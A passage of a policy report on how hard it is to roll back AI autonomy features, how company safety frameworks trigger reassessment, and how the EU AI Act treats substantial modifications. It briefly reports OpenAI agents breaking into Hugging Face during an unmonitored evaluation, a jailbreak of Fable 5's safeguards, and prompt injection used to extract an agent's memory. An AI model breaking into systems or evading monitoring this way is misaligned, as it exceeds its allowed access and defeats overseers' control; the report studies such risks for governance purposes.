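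Competition makes companies even less willing to withdraw a feature. A cautious company that does so bears the full loss, while its customers can get the same feature, with the same risk, from a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned largely from other industries and did not measure how often these pressures had prevented a rollback.

Commercial pressure can also favour withdrawal. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. But Bove also notes that open hostility with the government could have hindered Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public.

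Even a company indifferent to revenue would find the losses from withdrawing autonomy easier to observe than the benefits. Suppose a feature saves each of 10,000 users an hour a week and causes one serious accident a year on average. If the developer withdraws it, users will lose 10,000 hours in the first week and complain, while the benefit is an accident that does not happen. The chance of three months without an accident would be e^(−0.25), or about 78%, even with the feature still on, so a quiet quarter after the rollback is weak evidence that it worked. An accident-free run would have to last about three years before its probability with the feature on fell to 5%, the usual threshold for statistical evidence.

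Until an increase in AI autonomy launches, the hours it will save and the accidents it will cause are both forecasts. Afterwards, users can point to the hours they have saved, while the accidents may still be a forecast. This changes the company's internal debate about withdrawing the autonomy, even if nobody has revised the risk estimate.

### Rollbacks that did happen

Developers do reverse releases, sometimes quickly. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, changed the model's system prompt late on the Sunday after the rollout, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. Users had had the new personality for only a few days, and they already knew the version that replaced it.

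OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, after it had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days, as calculated by Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. OpenAI restored it as an option within days, or within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The return was not quite complete, because the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked.

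OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and this time it did not reverse the decision. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had more of the warmth and creativity that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share understates how attached the remaining users were. If it covers all users, it includes people on the free plan, who could not select the old model after August. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people.

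These cases concern a model or its personality. Microsoft's Recall is closer to an increase in autonomy because it works as a kind of memory. This Windows feature takes regular snapshots of the screen so that users can search their past activity. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 and planned to turn it on by default on a new line of PCs. Security researchers then showed how easily an intruder could read the stored data. In June, before the feature shipped, Microsoft made it opt-in, and it was still opt-in at its general release in April 2025.

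The clearest reversals of autonomy come from cars. In February 2022, after meetings with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Tesla disabled a function that had let nearly 54,000 cars with its Full Self-Driving test software roll slowly through some stop signs since October 2020. A year later, another safety recall included cars entering stop-sign junctions without fully stopping, so the fix was incomplete.

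In December 2023, while under investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla agreed to add warnings and attention checks to Autosteer in about two million cars. Drivers kept the steering function, which they had had since 2015. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, citing crashes in cars that already had the update. It noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse that part.

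Anthropic's short-lived move of some scripted Claude Code runs into auto mode, which it reversed within weeks, is a voluntary example.

The export-control case was much more abrupt. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and a government order barring access by foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

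The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day with a tighter restriction. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

| Case | What the rollback affected | Time since launch | Depth of dependence | Who forced it | Did it last? |
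|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Personality | Days | Shallow | OpenAI, after user feedback | Yes |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Model | 15 months | Deep for some users | OpenAI | No, back within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Model | 21 months | Deep for a small remainder | OpenAI | Yes |
| Microsoft Recall, June 2024 | Default for a memory feature | Not yet released | None | Microsoft, after criticism | Yes |
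| Tesla rolling stops, 2022 | Autonomy | 16 months | Limited, among test users | Regulator | Partly |
| Tesla Autosteer, 2023 | Conditions on autonomy | 8 years | Deep | Regulator | Partly, and the function stayed |
| Claude Code scripted runs, 2026 | Autonomy | Weeks | Probably shallow | Anthropic | Yes, as of mid-November |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Access to models | 3 days | Many users, but little time | US government | No, though a stricter safeguard stayed |

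### How far the cases support "rarely"

The voluntary rollbacks that lasted came before release, within weeks of it, or after most users had moved on. OpenAI's pause of its long-running internal model fits this pattern because few people were using it. OpenAI also removed, without warning, a model that some users relied on heavily, but relented within days. None of the eight cases shows a developer voluntarily withdrawing a widely used, long-established autonomy feature.

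Time since launch does not fully explain whether a withdrawal lasts. The Fable 5 suspension came three days after launch and still ended quickly, because Anthropic added a safeguard that resolved the government's objection. GPT-4o was older at its second removal than at its first, yet the second removal lasted. These two removals are the best comparison in the table because they involved the same company, the same product and many of the same users. But before the second removal, OpenAI gave notice, improved the replacement and moved most people to other models, so nobody can tell which of these changes mattered most.

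*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that regulators have a limited window in which to restrict a model before users' attachment spreads. The GPT-4o cases suggest that the window can reopen if the developer supplies an acceptable replacement. An acceptable replacement is harder to find for a permission than for a model. A new model can be warmer than the old one, but adding a permission prompt where there was none always makes the system less convenient.

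No systematic count of AI rollbacks appears to exist. The eight cases all attracted attention and differ in almost every respect, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. Quiet reversals, like the one for scripted runs, are easy to miss. When staff inside a company propose a rollback and lose the argument, there is no public record.

A researcher could start with the changelogs of a few products, list every autonomy increment over a year and check which remained twelve months later. The share withdrawn would still be hard to interpret. If a developer withdrew two of 100 increments, that would suggest lock-in if 20 had turned out to be too risky, but good release reviews if only two had. "Rarely" is a criticism only relative to the number of rollbacks that were needed, and nobody knows that number. The cases do support the narrower claim that a rollback becomes harder as use deepens and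 that developers act more readily while it is still easy.

### What makes reversal cheaper

The most useful preparation is to build a separate switch for each feature. O'Brien and colleagues describe restrictions short of shutdown, including limits on particular users, how often they can use a model, its features and what it can be used for. With such controls, the developer of the mail assistant could stop unattended purchases and leave overnight summaries running. Without them, it has to choose between doing nothing and shutting down a product that people need. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that shutting down or modifying a model conflicts with users' need for stability.

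Users need a fallback when an AI system is restricted or switched off. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on fallbacks with customers in advance, especially where an interruption could cause harm, and including the right to restrict a model in contracts. For an agent, the fallback is often a person. The Polish colonoscopy centres kept working without AI on some days, and detection still fell, which suggests that keeping a manual option is not enough and that someone also has to measure how well people perform without AI.

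Advance notice helps too. Wu draws on research into how software companies retire interfaces that other programs rely on, where the preferred practice is to mark a feature as deprecated and name an alternative before removing it. Similarly, under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can now turn some older models back on for a limited transition period. Giving users a choice may matter as much as giving them time. Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to demand rights, although this is a correlation among people who were already protesting.

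When a developer gives notice before removing a dangerous feature, users stay exposed to it until the removal date. Developers can reduce that exposure by restricting the riskiest part immediately and giving notice for the rest. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-4o, changing its instructions on Sunday night before starting the full rollback on Monday. Developers can also announce an expiry date at launch, so that users know about it before they build anything on the feature.

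## Whether company safety frameworks review product changes or only new models

A feature is easiest to restrict in its first weeks, so it matters what prompts a developer to reassess it. The largest developers set out these triggers in their safety frameworks. Most tie a new assessment to a new or more capable model. A few also mention tools, integrations or features, but usually with a condition that a small change will not meet.

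### Anthropic: from accumulated gains to scheduled reports

Versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, counted small changes together. Anthropic compared each model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, and repeated the assessment if effective compute had since risen fourfold or if six months of gains from finetuning and elicitation (techniques for getting more out of an existing model) had accumulated. Effective compute measures training computation but also credits better algorithms, so doubling both the computation and its efficiency would meet the fourfold threshold.

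Under the six-month rule, a series of minor improvements could not avoid assessment. But the assessment tested a model for dangerous capabilities and did not examine what a product allowed the model to do.

The interval was originally three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that pace forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) also discloses on its policy updates page that it finished one round three days late.

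Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The rules are in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and was still listed as current on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026).

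Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model and some internal ones. For each kind of threat, Anthropic assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, so the assessment doesn't depend on a comparison with the previous release. It also reviews notable changes in its safeguards since the last report and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision.

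Between scheduled reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks. Neither rule would apply if Anthropic gave an existing model memory, a stored credit card and permission to work overnight, so any assessment would wait for the next report.

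A risk report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a feature launched the day after that date could be in use for about seven months before a report covers it. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives July 15 as the date for the models in the August report. Anthropic then made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August and September, and in most of its other apps in October. The next report is due by about mid-February 2027.

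Unlike a trigger based on models, a schedule can catch a change that came with no release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with bioweapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. A review of only new models could easily have missed this. But the gap had lasted 11 months, and Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict, so the first report under the new policy had not settled the matter.

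### OpenAI's two frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers new frontier models, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and some changes to how OpenAI deploys an existing model. These changes include "significant new features", but only if a feature makes the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards inapplicable. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI can also reopen an assessment when new data appear, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

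The wording of this clause allows two readings, and how well it handles small changes depends on which one reviewers use. If they ask whether each feature alone makes the report inapplicable, they could answer no for most of the mail assistant's eight changes. If they compare the whole product with the original report each time, they should notice by version 5 that the report was written on the assumption that the user confirms every message.

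OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) published it on May 28 and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI updates its report on a model subject to EU law if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. One example is a model whose "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". This is the most direct reference to product changes in either company's current rules.

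Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

- the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice

The first exception sensibly uses the last report as its baseline, so changes made since then can add up. However, it counts only changes in capability. Suppose OpenAI adds six integrations in six months, each raising risk by 10%, and treats a rise of 25% as material. No integration is material by itself, but together they raise the risk by 77% (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77). The six-month check could still end at the first exception, because the model is the same. If OpenAI instead compared total risk with the last report after each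 integration, the third would exceed the threshold, bringing the total increase to 33%.

Another clause could help product reviews more than either trigger. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records why, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. For the mail assistant, one such condition would be that users no longer confirm each message. A product team that checked every change against this record would stop at version 5. This would require OpenAI to write the conditions in terms of permissions as well as model capabilities, and its product teams to consult them before each launch.

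### What OpenAI has changed since August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then found that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in response.

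*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. On August 7, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

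These rules take the scaffold into account, because the same model needs more monitoring once it has tools, but they apply mainly to OpenAI's own research. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

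In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Much of OpenAI's new scrutiny therefore comes before release. That makes sense after an accident during testing, but the mail assistant gains most of its autonomy after its model has been released.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind began with a cumulative rule similar to Anthropic's. In its first framework, from May 2024, it aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of finetuning progress. Under its September 2025 version, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

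In its February 2025 framework, Amazon commits to re-evaluating deployed models before major updates that could meaningfully improve their underlying capabilities.

Microsoft's framework, from the same month, comes closer to covering product changes. Under it, Microsoft screens its most capable models at least every six months for improvements made after training, including tooling. A model that shows frontier capabilities in the screening gets a deeper assessment. If a new tool expands what a model can do, the screening should therefore detect this within six months, even if nobody thought the tool was significant when it shipped.

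| Framework | What triggers an assessment | Main baseline | Who decides | Does a product change count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, versions 2.0–2.2 (2024–26) | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated gains | Last comprehensively assessed model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Only through better elicitation |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | A three-to-six-month schedule, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | Absolute risk | The same two, plus the board and trust in some cases | Only at the scheduled report |
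| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | New frontier models, major agents, and some deployment changes | Fixed capability thresholds | OpenAI's leadership | Yes, if existing reports no longer apply |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | Grounds to doubt the last risk decision, plus a six-monthly check | Last model report and fixed risk tiers | OpenAI, with oversight by its Irish subsidiary's board for EU purposes | Yes, if integrations materially raise risk |
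| Google DeepMind (2025) | First external release, then materially better versions | Capability thresholds and the earlier version | Internal safety councils | Only if it adds meaningful capability |
| Microsoft (2025) | Before deployment, then at least every six months | Risk levels, considering tools already available | Executive officers or their delegates | Yes, through tooling |
| Amazon (2025) | New frontier models and major updates | Capability thresholds | Senior executives | Only if it improves underlying capabilities |

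Suppose the mail assistant gains one feature a month while its model stays the same. Amazon's rule would probably not apply, because a stored credit card does not improve the underlying model. Anthropic's old rule and Microsoft's rule would each lead to a new assessment around version 6. Under its current policy, Anthropic would publish at least one Risk Report during the eight months.

Probably none of these assessments would examine the harms that matter most to the assistant's users. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. If the assistant made separate mistakes that cost a million users $1,000 each, the losses would total $1 billion, but each incident would fall far below the threshold.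 A single attack that caused the same losses to all those users at once might count.

The developers don't claim that their safety frameworks cover everything. Anthropic says it handles other concerns through its usage policy and separate research, and the kind of release review that OpenAI described in 2025 covers far more than catastrophic risks. But the most formal commitments, with named decision-makers and published results, apply to harms that a mail assistant is unlikely to cause on its own.

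### Fixed dates and moving rivals

Some frameworks use a baseline from a fixed year. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework measures how much more a model would help a novice than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. A baseline of today's tools would change as tools improved. The framework also measures AI's contribution to AI research against what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024.

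A company can still move a fixed baseline by amending its policy. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research originally referred to compressing two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April 2026 and revised it again in July. The threshold is now met if progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI. Anthropic does not consider it met if AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are slowing. The company described the April change as a clarification and the July one as a response to further discussion of a threshold that had proved difficult to define. It publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, so readers can assess the changes themselves.

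A developer can also learn more about this threshold by looking beyond its newest model. In its November 9 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. A day later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that the company had met the threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the system card assesses a single model while the filing considers the direction of development. Five days before the filing, METR had found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

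Anthropic could reach its conclusion about the trend because it had defined a reference point in advance. None of the frameworks in the table defines one for a product's autonomy, such as a limit on how many kinds of irreversible action an agent may take without approval.

Other clauses concern how a developer's risks compare with those its rivals create. Anthropic calls this comparison marginal risk analysis. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high but wants to proceed partly because rivals' systems already pose similar dangers, its report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard its public mission, must also approve the report.

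OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Meta's February 2025 framework covered only catastrophic outcomes that people could not already bring about with existing tools.

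A reasonable argument for such clauses is that withholding a capability does little good if people can get it elsewhere. But when several developers reason this way in turn, the industry's baseline for acceptable risk can rise with each release. If two companies alternate releases, and each accepts a system 10% riskier than the other's latest, eight releases will more than double the risk (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). OpenAI's rule would prevent this particular escalation if both companies followed it, since neither could have weaker safeguards than the other. Anthropic's marginal-risk clause sets no such limit, but the company commits to acknowledging significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

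### Which features received a published assessment

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 agents and rates 13 of them as having frontier levels of autonomy. Of those 13, only the four with their own system cards had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The researchers found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 of the 30 agents.

Three of those four agents (ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) launched with a model trained for the purpose. Developers normally publish a system card for a new model anyway, so these cases don't show what happens when a product gains autonomy without a new model. Comparing them with features added to existing models is more informative.

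| Feature | New model? | Published safety evidence about the feature |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex, May 2025 | Yes | Addendum to a model's system card |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes | Its own system card |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, October 2025 | Yes | Its own model card |
| ChatGPT's expanded memory, April 2025 | No | No separate assessment known |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | No | Attack tests in the launch announcement |
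| Claude Code's auto mode, 2026 | No | Tests in engineering posts and announcements |
| OpenAI's dots, September 2026 | No | Appendix to the Astra system card |
| Claude chat merged with Cowork, 2026 | No | No separate assessment known |

All three features that arrived with a new model had a formal safety document. Of the five added to existing models, only dots had one. Two others came with test results outside the formal documents, and Anthropic's results for auto mode were more detailed than many system cards. Eight well-known cases can't establish a rate, and the companies may have assessed memory and the merged product internally. But the cases suggest that companies publish safety assessments more reliably when they release a new model than when they give an existing one more autonomy.

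The dots appendix shows that a developer can document a feature in the same way as a model. ChatGPT agent is an example of why this can be worthwhile. OpenAI launched it with ChatGPT's memory switched off because an attacker might use an injected instruction to extract what the agent remembered about its user. Memory is part of the scaffold, so reviewers who looked only at the underlying model would have had no reason to consider it.

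Risk Reports also focus on models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) organises its long chapter on misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developer did not intend, around the relevant models and a series of claims about them. The chapter has sections on parts of the scaffold (monitoring, sandboxing and classifiers that block actions), but these cover Anthropic's internal deployments, not the settings that customers use.

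### The case for reviewing the model

Developers have good reason to concentrate on models, because a single model may run inside thousands of products, many built by other companies, and nobody could reassess it for every change. Testers can instead find out the most a model can do by giving it the best available tools and scaffolds and turning off its tendency to refuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for such tests.

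Testers look for the highest capability a model can reach at a dangerous task in any scaffold they can build. If that is safely below the danger threshold, the argument goes, every product using the model is below it too, including products that nobody has designed yet. Adding memory or removing a permission prompt can't give the model an ability it lacked in the best scaffold, so one thorough assessment would cover years of small product changes.

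The argument is valid, but it depends on testers finding something close to a model's maximum capability. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on capability because scaffolds keep improving. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason before answering or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low. Even perfect testers can't use tools that haven't been invented yet, so Microsoft's six-monthly screening of tooling is a useful addition.

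The argument that a product is safe because its model lacks dangerous capabilities also fails once the model crosses the threshold. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The safety of products built on Astra therefore depends on monitoring, access limits and filters, and a product change can weaken any of these. As models become more capable, an assessment of the model alone covers less of the risk.

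The model was capable enough from the start to cause most of the mail assistant's possible harms. Forwarding a private file to a stranger, for example, requires a mailbox and permission to send, but no special skill. A test of maximum capability doesn't measure how often the model has an opportunity to cause such harm or whether anyone is there to prevent it, and each of the eight changes affects both.

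Results from tests of how a model tends to behave carry over better between products. The newer Claude models resisted nearly all of Trajectory Labs' attacks even without auto mode's classifier, and such resistance makes every product built on the model safer. But those tests covered coding sessions, so they would not show how the same model responds to a planted note that it saved to memory weeks earlier.

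In its August report, Anthropic also concluded that misaligned models were less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company, where they can affect the training of their successors. If so, Anthropic is right to review internal use most intensively. However, the customer's overnight mail agent still gets only the ordinary release review, which may compare it only with last month's version.

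## Which changes trigger a new assessment under AI law

The European Union's AI Act can require a new assessment of a product even when its model has not changed. It also covers smaller harms than company safety frameworks do, including discrimination against a single job applicant. But the requirement applies only to AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and only from December 2027.

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law requires an outside body to assess. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and critical infrastructure. The list includes tools that rank job applicants but not mail assistants.

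The provider of a high-risk system (the company that markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it. This means showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

### What counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change large enough to require a fresh conformity assessment. Under the definition in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, a change qualifies if it meets three conditions:

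1. It happens after the system has gone on the market or into use.
2. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
3. It either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Because human oversight is one of the requirements, removing a permission prompt can be a substantial modification even if the model, its accuracy and its purpose stay the same. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 128*, a non-binding explanatory passage, sets a lower threshold that includes any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new software architecture.

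The definition uses a fixed baseline, the initial assessment. This works well for numerical requirements. Suppose a provider documents 95% accuracy, sets a minimum of 90% and then ships updates that each lower accuracy by one percentage point. The sixth update takes accuracy below that minimum, even though it is no larger than the others. Human oversight has no such number. A recruiter who used to read every rejection letter might start reading only a sample, then only the borderline cases, then a weekly summary. A reviewer who considers one change at a time, as the definition's wording suggests, could accept each of these steps.

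Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, shows how hard it can be to apply the definition. In his example, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then also uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds video analysis. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover them. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

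- using the tool for every job the company advertises
- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications
- changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings
- replacing the underlying model with a newer version

### The exemption for planned changes

A change that the provider foresaw in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43* explicitly applies this rule to systems that keep learning after release, provided the technical documentation describes the changes. Medical-device regulators have more experience with plans for such changes.

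Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. The provider of the mail assistant could list all eight changes at the start and avoid reassessment later. If it properly assessed them together, someone would have reviewed version 8 as a whole before version 1 shipped. The exemption weakens protection only if a provider can list future changes without testing how they combine.

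Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after an unplanned substantial change, even if the current customer just keeps using the system. But according to Schnurr, the Commission's guide to product rules lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. This saves work but is risky for an agent, because individually safe updates can cause failures in combination, and a provider can't always tell in advance which aspects a new feature will affect.

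The Act's treatment of feature previews is also unclear. It exempts testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that a trial of an updated version inside an existing service could count either as research or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a high-risk provider may need a new assessment before it can learn from a staged release. The Act separately allows real-world tests of high-risk systems if the provider has a testing plan, registers the test and obtains participants' informed consent.

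### Who assesses the change and who answers for it

Providers of hiring tools assess their own systems, so they decide whether a change is substantial and, if so, whether the changed tool passes the new assessment. Authorities can check these decisions later.

Some other systems, including certain biometric ones, need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that governments authorise for this work. Under the rules reproduced in a guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. It also carries out periodic audits, which could reveal unreported changes. The guide's own section on substantial modification does not mention changes that add up.

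Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a customer or other third party becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes the purpose of another system so that system becomes high-risk. The original company then stops being the provider of that system. It must still supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out its product being turned into a high-risk system.

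This could matter for users who loosen approval requirements. Schnurr's retailer changes its tool's risks through a settings page, without touching the code, much as a recruiter does by saving a "do not ask again" rule. That may make the recruiter's employer a provider, probably depending on whether the vendor's first assessment anticipated the setting. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider about a modification. The vendor may therefore know only about its own eight changes, and the customer only about its settings.

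### The new dates and the systems they leave out

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law.

High-risk systems already on the market by then have to comply only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

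Suppose a company starts selling the mail assistant as a hiring tool in January 2027 and adds one feature a month from February. Version 8 would ship in September, more than two months before the rules apply in December. The company could then sell it indefinitely without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. It would be hard to judge whether a series of small changes made after the rules apply added up to a significant change. A recital in the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but the definition of a substantial modification refers to an initial conformity assessment, which version 8 would never have had.

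The postponement therefore gives companies a reason to add autonomy early and keep later changes small. It also has a practical justification, because the technical standards and national authorities that providers need were not ready on time.

Guidance is also late. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk classification on May 19, 2026, after missing a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). Businesses had until July 23 to comment (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). The Commission also plans separate guidelines on substantial modification (*Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice reposted by EOC), which Schnurr still described as forthcoming in June. None of these guidelines will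 bind the courts.

### General-purpose assistants have no baseline

A general-purpose assistant that isn't high-risk never undergoes a conformity assessment, so it has no assessed purpose or documented limits to compare a later change against. Schnurr concludes that the modification rules, which depend on that comparison, do not work the same way for such systems.

In his example, a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff. People in human resources still rank applicants by hand but begin asking the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills and degrees. Nobody decides to deploy a hiring tool, so it's unclear whether or when the assistant's purpose has changed. A low threshold for a change of purpose would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems.

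In an agentic version of the example, which is closer to the mail assistant, the developer gives the assistant tools, planning and reasoning so that it can act much more independently. Once connected to a company's systems, it may carry out part of a hiring process on its own initiative while pursuing a broader task. Article 25 is written for cases where a person or company changes the purpose, and Schnurr considers it poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

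The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify some general assistants as high-risk from the start. Under the draft, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider markets it for a broad range of uses and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones, particularly where those are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes such uses. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft also covers agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

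On this reading, two technically identical assistants could be treated very differently. A company that excludes hiring throughout its instructions and marketing avoids both the assessment and the baseline it would provide, while a company that does not exclude it has to assess its product. Most developers would presumably choose the exclusion. New features could make that exclusion harder to sustain, because an assistant that remembers people, searches the web and sends email can clearly screen applicants. The Commission may still change the draft.

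### Four hospital systems and a periodic check

Even high-risk systems with a baseline can become riskier without a substantial modification. Schnurr imagines a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment:

- System A estimates a patient's surgical risk.
- System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic.
- System C watches patients after surgery, with tighter alarm thresholds for those whom A rated high-risk.
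- System D uses C's predictions to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned this update, so it probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. But the vendors of Systems B and C tested them on the old scores, and the new scores mean something slightly different. System C may now raise its alarms too late, even though nobody has changed it.

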